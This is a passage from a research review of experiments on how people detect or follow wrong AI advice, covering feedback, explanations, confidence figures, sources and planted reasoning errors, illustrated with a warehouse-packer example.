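With subtasks, people got 73 more questions right where the AI was right and 52 fewer where it was wrong. That is a net gain of 21 right answers, but people caught about 40% fewer of the AI's errors. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, for example, people gave the right verdict on 89.7% without assistance, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

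Showing raters alternatives helped less than one might hope. When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a task about detecting lies and 16% in one about values. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. That candidate may have come with a more convincing rationale, or the wrong answers that models rank highly may also seem plausible to people. The subtask method was meant to leave the difficult parts to people, but on a test of cultural knowledge Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

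Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so factors other than the assistance may have contributed to the differences. The model also sometimes had advantages when working alone. On the cultural and fact-checking questions, for example, it could search for information only when working alone, so the advice people saw may have been worse than the answers the model gave by itself.

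### Answers in place of "I don't know"

When people have too little information to choose an answer, the best response is to decline. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to do so. In five online experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model that was almost always wrong about these details.

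In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it might on a packer's screen, and the figures were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake. Participants in one experiment also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 without the model and 75.9 with it.

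Participants with the model answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they got 9.2% right, compared with 27.5% for those without the model. So some of them must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants had little way of knowing this. When the researchers tested three leading models on the questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the others, so someone used to such models could reasonably expect a good answer. She may have reasoned well from a mistaken assumption, like the packer who underestimates her software's error rate.

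Paying people for accuracy made them slightly more careful. In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so a person should answer only if she thinks she has at least an even chance of being right. In the first of these, paid participants with the model declined 2% of the questions and got 17% right. That works out to an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for those without the model. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, those with the model declined 8% instead of 2% and asked for advice less often, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3.

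Shaw and Nave (2026) call a related behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which a person lets the AI judge whether an answer is good enough. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave's experiments secretly varied whether the AI was right. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and this pattern continued even after the AI had made errors. Neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated it, so hurry is probably not the main cause. The evacuation experiment can't test this because the alarm put all its participants under pressure.

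### Feedback on a consistently wrong assistant

Workers often don't learn whether an instruction was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether participants learned if the advice they received was right. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, facts and logic, and said how confident they were. They then received advice on five and could change their answers.

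The clearest test used 420 psychology undergraduates. Some discussed each question with a language model instructed to persuade them. Others saw only a sentence saying that a particular answer was correct, with no reason, much as a packer sees only a box number. On the first four questions, the advice was either right every time or wrong every time. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. For the fifth question, the experiment used the one that the student had already answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the advice supported a wrong answer.

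The table gives the share of students who switched from their right answer to the wrong one.

| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier questions | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Bare answer | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Bare answer | No | 19% | 16% |

Without feedback, students were about as likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row as one that had been right four times, and the difference was not significant. With feedback, most students stopped following the bad assistant, but students also became more willing to follow the good one, whose fifth answer was wrong. Feedback therefore helps a worker judge how reliable a system is overall, but it can make her less likely to catch a reliable system's occasional error.

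Students followed bare answers less often than advice given in a persuasive conversation, but they were worse at telling whether the bare answers were right. During the first four questions, when students had no feedback and the assistant disagreed with them, those in conversation switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 33 points. Those given bare answers switched 25% of the time when the assistant was right and 32% when it was wrong, a difference of −7 points, which is no better than guessing. Students can look for flaws in an argument, but they can check a bare answer only against their own knowledge. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

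Even clear feedback didn't always stop people from following a bad assistant. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 123 undergraduates received feedback, but they had been very unsure about the last question. The assistant still persuaded 61% of them after making four errors in a row. They had only two answers to choose from, so a student who had concluded that the assistant was always wrong could have picked the other one.

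Trust seems to have started high and fallen when people saw errors. Packers in a warehouse that introduces new software may therefore follow most of its instructions from the first day. They will become more selective only if somebody tells them when those instructions result in broken kettles.

### Prior answers, expertise and the source's standing

People often first suspect that advice is wrong when it conflicts with their own answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people resisted advice more when they had been more confident of their first answer. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

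Confidence still helped people who were right. Jones and colleagues combined their four experiments and estimated how much more persuasive a language model was when it argued for a right answer than for a wrong one. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident and about 17 points for people who had been 90% confident. More confident people were harder to persuade if they were right, but confidence made much less difference if they were wrong. Perhaps those who were right had reasons to weigh against the model's argument, while those who were wrong only felt certain.

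Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more accurate answers but were no better at resisting persuasion. This seems to conflict with the radiology results, but few participants claimed advanced knowledge, and a couple of university physics courses provide far less training than years of reading mammograms. Training may protect people only if it covers the particular cues in the task. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a greater liking for effortful thinking were slightly more resistant.

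People might also follow an AI because they think highly of AI. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited adults online and compared a language model with human advisers given the same instructions. Across all questions, participants ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. Nobody told them which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with the model guessed correctly.

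The model's status as an AI is probably not the main reason for this difference. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in far more of its conversations. About half of the participants with a human adviser mistakenly thought they were talking to an AI, and they were about as likely to be persuaded as the others (51% and 47%, not a significant difference). Believing that advice came from an AI apparently had little effect by itself. A more direct test would show people identical messages attributed to different sources. This would also be closer to a packer's situation, because the instructions on her screen come without arguments.

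### Larger and smaller errors

A packer should find it easier to notice a box that is far too small than one that is slightly too small. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides evidence on this from a study of an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw the AI's scores with its reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could revise their own. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors. They had told the participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had altered anything.

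We count an expert as flagging a score if she gave it one of the two lowest agreement ratings. Experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of the scores that were about right. We calculated the last two columns below from the flagging rates, using the same 10% false-alarm rate for errors of every size.

| Distance of planted score from the original | Errors flagged | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
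| 2 points | 29% | 19 points | 0.7 |
| 3 points | 41% | 31 points | 1.1 |
| 4 points | 55% | 45 points | 1.4 |

Larger errors were easier to catch, as expected, but experts still missed a surprising 45% of four-point errors. An error of that size turns the best possible score on this scale into the worst, or the reverse. The researchers had already removed planted errors that an expert couldn't check from the video.

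One reason may be that teaching quality is partly a matter of taste. The experts often disagreed with each other before they saw any AI scores, and the reference scores came from a single researcher, who had read both the AI's comments and the experts' views. An expert who agreed with a planted score may already have held that opinion. There is less room for disagreement about whether a box closes. The experts also caught more cases of undeserved praise (51%) than of undeserved criticism (40%), though only nine planted scores gave undeserved praise.

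### Noticing without acting

Experts in the video study seldom changed their own scores. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without necessarily changing their ratings. This is true but little cause for concern, because the experts had scored the videos before they saw the AI's scores, and an expert who rejected a planted score had no reason to revise her own. A low revision rate for planted errors can therefore mean that experts correctly rejected them. Of the ratings that experts did revise where the AI's score was a planted error, the researchers counted 17% as moving towards that score and away from the right one.

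In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, researchers gave radiology residents wrong estimates of a patient's risk, then asked them to categorise the breast images and recommend what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, residents still changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. They chose the wrong category but made the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

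The residents had read the image correctly, so better images wouldn't have helped them. They may not have realised that their reading contradicted the AI, or they may have thought the AI had information that wasn't in the image. Some may have been cautious, like a pilot who shuts down an engine because of a fire message he half believes. An estimate that is too high could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, which a resident may well consider a smaller mistake than missing a cancer.

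Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. Students who had received feedback and whose assistant had been wrong four times followed its advice on 61% of the final questions. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation, the same students gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 7. However, they gave this rating after the final question, when some had just learned that the assistant had misled them again.

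Students without feedback resisted wrong answers more than right ones in the early conversations, yet by the end they trusted a bad assistant as much as a good one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A packer might similarly fetch a larger box every few orders without ever wondering whether the software had a fault.

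Most experiments can't detect such gaps, because they record only the final choice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. It lists 18 studies of people using AI systems, only two of which examine scepticism. Companies often add a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, to make people more sceptical. In one of the studies, such a warning made no difference to how medical students used ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. Another intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, perhaps because people then know which answers to check.

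### Planted error rates and low stakes

Errors are far more common in these experiments than in most workplaces. Of the last 40 mammogram suggestions, 30% were wrong. In the video study, researchers had altered 34 of 120 scores, about 28%, and almost all the AI's answers to the film questions were wrong. A rational worker challenges fewer instructions when errors are rarer, so people who catch 44% of errors in an experiment would probably catch a smaller share if one instruction in 100 were wrong. This assumes that participants realised how common the errors were. Without feedback they may not have, and a lower error rate would then change their behaviour less.

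The share of errors that people catch in each experiment also depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted. Dong and colleagues kept errors that experts could check, which made them easier to catch. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that people would find hard, and Jones and colleagues told a language model to argue for wrong answers as persuasively as it could. Workers who receive a faulty packing rule don't face that kind of persuasion. Comparisons within an experiment, such as between results with and without feedback, are therefore more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

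Most participants had little at stake. The film experiments paid a basic £0.30, and some groups could also gain or lose 10 cents a question. The undergraduates got nothing extra for being right. People with more to lose might check more carefully. But low stakes can't fully explain why people followed wrong advice, since they also followed the robot when they had reason to think the building was on fire.

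The experiments were also short. Jones and colleagues gave each person five pieces of advice in one session, while a packer may receive hundreds of instructions a day for years. Over that time, she might learn how the software usually behaves, or stop looking at its instructions critically.

Finally, most of these participants received advice rather than instructions. A student who rejected the assistant's answer didn't have to explain the decision to a supervisor and didn't fall behind on a quota.

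## Experiments that vary how much the system shows

A packer who sees just "Box 4" on her screen can check it only against the goods. Her employer could also show her the stored measurements, the rule the software applied or the software's confidence score. Researchers test the effect of such additions by giving everyone the same advice, right in some cases and wrong in others, and varying only the information shown with it.

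Every such experiment raises two questions: whether the fuller display changes how often workers follow instructions, and whether it helps them tell correct instructions from incorrect ones. A fuller display can change how often workers follow instructions without helping them spot the incorrect ones.

### What a system can show

| What the system shows | On the packer's screen | What she can compare it with |
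|---|---|---|
| State | "Single-parcel mode", or the kettle's stored height | The order, or a tape measure |
| Reasons | "Items take up less volume than the box" | What she knows about umbrellas |
| Confidence | "71% sure" | Only the software's past record |
| Sources | A link to the supplier's data sheet | The stored measurements |
| Predicted results | A drawing of the packed box | The goods on her table |

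Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory sorted much of what a system can show into three levels of agent transparency, where an agent is software that plans or acts for a person. Level 1 shows the agent's current state, goal and plan. Level 2 adds its reasons, and level 3 adds predicted results and how uncertain they are. In most experiments, each level includes the ones below it, so when people do better at level 3, it's hard to tell which addition helped.

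Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that an explanation may give reasons why an answer is correct without describing how the system arrived at it. Language models usually provide this kind of explanation. It leaves the system as opaque as before, but it may still contain something a person can check.

### Reasons that raise agreement with right and wrong advice

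*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks in which people and an AI were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other. Online workers in the United States judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was mostly positive, or answered 20 questions from a prep book for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone with AI help saw a recommended answer and a confidence figure. Some also saw reasons for the answer, given as highlighted words in the reviews or as a sentence or two of argument for the LSAT questions.

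On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%. Adding reasons made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw reasons for the recommended answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The beer reviews had only two possible answers, so on that task these people must have followed the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

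Few people seem to have used the reasons to check the AI. In comments sampled from about 330 people who had seen reasons, only 17 mentioned doing this, while 29 mentioned using the reasons to read faster. Reading faster is risky with reviews, because a review may open with praise and end with criticism, and someone who stops at the highlighted praise misses the evidence against the AI's answer. The LSAT arguments had a different weakness, which was that participants more or less had to solve the puzzle to find the flaw. The researchers had written a supporting argument for every possible answer, and those for wrong answers matched the tone and length of those for correct ones.

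Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasons were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were easy to spot, and that participants learned from them to rely on the AI less. The researchers told participants after each review whether their answer was right, but packers seldom get this feedback on their screens.

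Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a language model. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers they had prepared in advance using real systems and attributed to a fictitious model called Theta. When the answers came with explanations, people relied more on both right and wrong ones. They were also more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, even though one might have exposed a mistake.

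Professionals may be harder to persuade, but explanations don't necessarily help them either. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States short case descriptions with chest X-rays and asked what was causing each patient's breathing failure. Some saw predictions from an ordinary AI model, and others saw predictions the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by tying a diagnosis of pneumonia to the patient's age. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had supposedly influenced the prediction.

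| What the clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% |
| Ordinary AI with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 63.9% |

Clinicians scored about 11 points lower with the biased AI, and heat maps recovered only about two of those points, a difference that could easily be chance. The heat maps don't seem to have made the harm worse, whereas the reasons shown with the beer reviews did. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output but not how they influenced it, so a clinician who sees a bright patch over the lung learns very little that she could dispute.

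### A visible formula and an odd apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) went further in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* and showed some people the entire model. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the formula's estimate, but only some saw the formula itself. Its simplest version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then applied a fixed adjustment.

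Most of the apartments were ordinary, but the researchers invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that few buyers would want. Anyone who could see the formula had the information to see why the price was too high.

Yet people who saw the formula corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. In the first experiment, their own estimates stayed closer to the inflated price. The second experiment scaled prices down to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused people, and produced the same result.

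Persuasion doesn't explain this well. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the simplest formula followed it no more closely than people using a hidden, more complicated one, although they were better at predicting its estimates. They would have done better on these apartments by following it more, since it was more accurate than they were.

The later experiments suggest that the formula drew attention away from the apartment. In the third, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any formula, and showing the formula then did no detectable harm. In the fourth, some participants saw a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who didn't get the notice again did worse if they could see the formula, but this difference largely disappeared among those who did get it.

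In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the formula's estimate before giving their own. Those who could see the formula tended to guess high, which may have raised their own estimates. The researchers removed the guessing from the fourth experiment and the harm remained, so the guessing can't fully explain it.

A warehouse could make the same mistake by adding the packing rule and a column of measurements to the screen. The packer might spend her few seconds on the figures and never look at the umbrella. The warning "unusually long item" would probably help her more, if the software can detect such items.

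### Mazes in which checking was cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, as in the cost-of-checking inequality. They argue that in most earlier experiments, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people had no reason to check more when they saw one.

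To test this, they asked online participants in the United States to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Participants who saw the path could therefore check the suggestion by looking for a wall along it, while the others had to solve the maze.

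In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Their overall accuracy also rose, which suggests they hadn't simply become suspicious of every suggestion.

Other participants received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation. Written directions describe a route as fully as a highlighted line, but the reader has to trace them through the maze step by step. This comparison is the best evidence that the effort of checking matters, because it changed the effort without changing the content.

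Another version of the display was meant to make errors impossible to miss. It coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. On average, the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong exits. The group was very small, but the result is unsurprising because the display marked where the path went wrong.

The researchers made sure that a wrong suggestion always left a visible mark. Few real systems can do that, and their explanations may look perfect when the answer is wrong. Suppose the packing software drew a picture of the packed box. If its rule ignored the umbrella's length, the picture might show the umbrella sticking out of the box, and the packer would catch the error at a glance. If the catalogue contained the measurements of last year's smaller kettle, the picture would show a small kettle fitting inside, and she would notice the error only if she compared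 the picture with the actual kettle.

### Advice on unmanned vehicles

Some of the best evidence that transparency can help comes from simulated control of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked volunteers to choose plans for missions involving several of these vehicles. An agent recommended a first choice and an alternative. Its first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each set because it had not accounted for outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

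Each participant used displays at all three levels of transparency. The more the displays showed, the better participants were at accepting the agent's first choice when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide and reported no greater workload. This kind of display was well suited to exposing the agent's mistakes, because a participant who had read the intelligence report and could see what the agent based its plan on was well placed to notice what the plan left out.

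Gegoff, Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues (2023) used a similar task in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with advice that was right 65% of the time for some participants and 90% for others. A more transparent display led to faster and more accurate decisions overall. It also removed the extra rejections of right advice that came with the less reliable system, but not the extra acceptance of wrong advice that came with the more reliable one.

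That last result counts against the hope that transparency will help workers catch a good system's rare mistakes. But it is roughly what the cost-of-checking inequality predicts, because even an easy check may not be worth making when the system is usually right.

### Sources and evidence

A source gives people something outside the answer to compare it with. When Kim and colleagues added clickable sources to Theta's answers, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones, though explanations increased reliance on right answers more than sources did.

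Sources help only if they are reliable and people open them. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that search engines built on language models often gave inaccurate sources and made statements their sources didn't support. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Show me the evidence* that in earlier studies only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence much easier to open. They asked 208 English-speaking online participants to assess eight claims, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict, a certainty percentage and two boxes that opened pieces of evidence in the same window. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's degree of certainty,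 and a third saw no reasons.

| Reasons shown | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Discrimination | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| For the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
| For the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

The kind of reason made no significant difference to either follow rate. However, people who saw reasons were much less likely to open all the evidence, apparently because they treated the reasons as a summary. This did little harm here, where most people still opened some of the evidence, but it could do more harm when a summary misrepresents long documents that people don't want to read.

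Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the AI regardless of which explanation they saw. That is plausible, and participants said they used the evidence more than anything else on the screen. But everyone in the experiment had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without it. Participants could also do more research without penalty, whereas a packer who stops to investigate falls behind.

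In an early trial of the design, the researchers asked five people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. People read the evidence and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and limited each claim to five minutes. A worker with good evidence and plenty of time may not need the system's reasons, or even its advice.

### Contradictions, omissions and tone

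Inconsistencies in an explanation can also alert people to a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT and saw that they took inconsistent statements as a sign of unreliability. In the main experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictory statements. People relied less on those wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations or no explanation. The researchers hadn't added the inconsistencies deliberately, so those three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

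In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in an AI's reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers one case, with a picture, a short description of a situation, and the AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out a necessary step, contradicted itself, or included an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

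People flagged 15.5% of the sound chains. The last two columns of the table use that figure as the false-alarm rate for all three kinds of error.

| Planted error | Flagged | Discrimination | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 39.4% | 24 points | 0.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51 points | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 54 points | 1.5 |

Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to notice that a missing step is absent, much as the pilots had to notice that the glideslope pointer had vanished from their display. Some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case they hadn't overlooked anything important. Participants knew they were looking for errors, so people who read such explanations in passing would probably catch fewer.

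People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict more than those who flagged one, with average ratings of 4.08 and 3.30 out of 7. The average for sound reasoning was 4.21. People who agree with a verdict may check the reasons for it less closely, but finding an error may also make people agree less. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreement reduces attention. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people for their own verdicts before showing them any reasoning.

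The researchers also varied how confident the wording was. People flagged 50% of chains written in a hedged tone ("might", "perhaps"), 47% in a neutral tone and 41% in a confident one ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Agreement and trust barely changed. These percentages appear to include the sound chains, so confident wording may have made people less willing to flag any chain (a higher criterion, in signal detection terms) without making errors harder to see.

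### Confidence figures

A confidence number can be a useful cue if it matches the system's record, but readers can do little with a word like "definitely". Bansal and colleagues adjusted the AI's confidence figures in their review tasks to fit its actual accuracy. In each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 with lower confidence and on one of the 25 with higher confidence. A low figure was therefore a useful cue to error but not a strong one, since it was about twice as likely when the recommendation was wrong (seven of eight) as when it was right (18 of 42).

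Some participants accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was above a threshold, typically between 80% and 90%, and were more suspicious below it. This is sensible, but it makes them unlikely to catch a mistake the AI is confident about. Bansal and colleagues tried to improve on this strategy by highlighting evidence for both answers whenever confidence was low. Participants then agreed with low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, perhaps because people who distrust an answer still have to find the right one.

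People follow a confidence figure even when it carries no information. Warren and colleagues chose claims so that the system's certainty was high as often for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty, compared with 47% of those with low certainty. They saw only eight claims and got no feedback, so they couldn't find out that the figure was uninformative.

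A packer could learn over thousands of orders whether "90% sure" means nine boxes in ten are right, if somebody tells her which boxes were wrong. If nobody does, the employer has to test the confidence figures before displaying them.

### Explanations that are wrong or misread

An explanation that people use to judge an answer may itself be wrong about the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three easily confused qualities of an explanation: whether it matches what the model computed, whether it seems reasonable to people, and whether it helps them do something. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

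Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much it matters when an explanation doesn't match the AI's computation. Their 200 participants saw line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A highlighted stretch of each graph supposedly showed what the AI had used. The highlight was fully correct for some participants and overlapped the stretch the AI had actually used by 85%, 70% or 55% for others. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 more.

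People predicted the AI's answers less accurately with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants scored well above chance. Some of those who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what the AI had used. The experiment measured whether people understood the AI, not whether they caught its errors. Still, a person who can't work out a system's rule from a correct explanation will struggle to notice when the rule is bad.

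Baer and colleagues also review earlier experiments with plainly wrong explanations. In one, the explanations made people worse at identifying birds, especially people who weren't experts. In another, about architectural styles, people also did worse when they later worked without the AI. A bad reason on a packer's screen might teach her a false rule that she would keep using after the software was fixed.

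People can also draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI that assessed applications for a higher credit limit. Participants usually read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted to know something an explanation didn't show, they often answered from their own assumptions without realising it. For example, some judged how important a factor was from the shape of a curve, although that kind of curve can't show importance.

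Offering these participants more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct them. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that stated what the current explanation could not show before offering another. In an online study with 316 participants, this made people significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation didn't support. A misread explanation can produce false alarms as well as missed errors. A packer who sees "main factor: height" may conclude that the software ignored width, and reject a good box.

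### Cheap comparison or persuasion?

Transparency may help when it gives people something they can easily compare with independent evidence, and otherwise mainly persuade them, which would reconcile these findings. The table compares this idea with the results that have separate follow rates, or something close to them.

| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Cheap to check? |
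|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for beer reviews and LSAT answers (Bansal and colleagues) | More | More | No for the LSAT, fairly for reviews |
| Explanations of factual answers (Kim and colleagues) | More | More | Seldom |
| Sources for factual answers (Kim and colleagues) | More | Less | Fairly |
| Highlighted path, large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Not separated | Less | Yes |
| Written path, large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Not separated | No clear change | No |
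| Reasons alongside evidence (Warren and colleagues) | No clear change | No clear change | Yes, but equally so without them |
| Pricing formula (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) | No clear change | More | In principle |

The claim about easy comparison holds up fairly well. The experiments on vehicle control also fit it, since participants had information that the agent lacked. But only the maze experiments deliberately varied the effort of checking. In the others, anyone applying the claim has to judge the effort afterwards, and may call a check easy just because people succeeded. Clinicians, for instance, could compare a heat map with the X-ray in a second or two, but this hardly helped them.

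The claim that hard-to-check explanations persuade people has weaker support. Written directions through a maze were tedious to check but didn't make people more likely to accept a wrong exit. The pricing formula did harm, apparently by distracting people, but it didn't persuade anyone to follow it on ordinary apartments. An explanation that people can't easily check may therefore persuade them, distract them or have little effect, and these experiments don't show how to predict which.

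Contradictions don't fit neatly either, because a reader can find one without independent evidence. The successful displays all looked different when the advice was wrong. Every wrong path crossed a wall, and an explanation that contradicts itself is more likely to accompany a wrong answer. By contrast, the LSAT arguments for wrong answers had the same form as those for right ones. In terms of signal detection theory, a display improves sensitivity only if it contains a cue that the advice is wrong, however quick it is to read.

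This is a problem with language models, which can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. Park and colleagues examined reasoning produced by six models that work with images and text, and found missing steps in roughly 56–68% of the chains. Missing steps were the most common flaw and also the one that people were worst at noticing. Models asked to check the same kind of reasoning caught 31% of the omissions, but they caught 79%, with no more false alarms, when the prompt described the types of error to look for. A similar checklist might help people, though Park and colleagues didn't test one.

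## Records of workers overriding algorithms

Software that tells warehouse packers which box to use can also record which box they used. These logs cover people doing their actual jobs, where mistakes can damage goods, and may hold hundreds of thousands of decisions. But there is usually no record of which instructions were wrong.

An override in the log doesn't always mean that the worker detected an error. A packer who takes a larger box than the algorithm recommended may have seen that the item won't fit in the smaller one, but she may also have run out of small boxes or be hurrying to earn a bonus. Some overrides reject correct instructions that the worker thought were wrong, a mistake that even a perfectly rational worker sometimes makes. The log also leaves out cases where workers noticed an error but followed the instruction anyway, and someone has to ask them to find out why.

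Two warehouses can have the same override rate even if their packers differ greatly in how well they detect errors. In this invented example, packers at each warehouse receive 1,000 instructions, 50 of them wrong, and override 58.

| | Warehouse A | Warehouse B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong instructions | 30 | 5 |
| Overrides of right instructions | 28 | 53 |
| Wrong instructions followed | 20 of 50 (40%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
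| Right instructions followed | 922 of 950 (97%) | 897 of 950 (94%) |
| Discrimination | 57 points | 4 points |

### The outcome of the path not taken

To judge an override, an employer has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the worker had obeyed. Suppose an algorithm tells a packer to ship a kettle in box 4, but the packer uses the larger box 5 and the kettle arrives intact. It might also have arrived intact in box 4, with less cardboard, but nobody can check that after the parcel has shipped.

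Comparing orders where packers overrode the algorithm with orders where they followed it doesn't show whether overriding wastes time, because packers override awkward orders, which would have been slow to pack in any box. If overridden orders take 90 seconds to pack and the others take 60, the extra half minute may come from the orders rather than the overriding.

Researchers need decisions to vary partly by chance, independently of workers' reasons for making them. A company can randomly vary the instructions, or let a random share of overrides take effect and block the rest. A court can't easily do either, but cases may reach its judges more or less at random.

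### Better information or a difficult instruction

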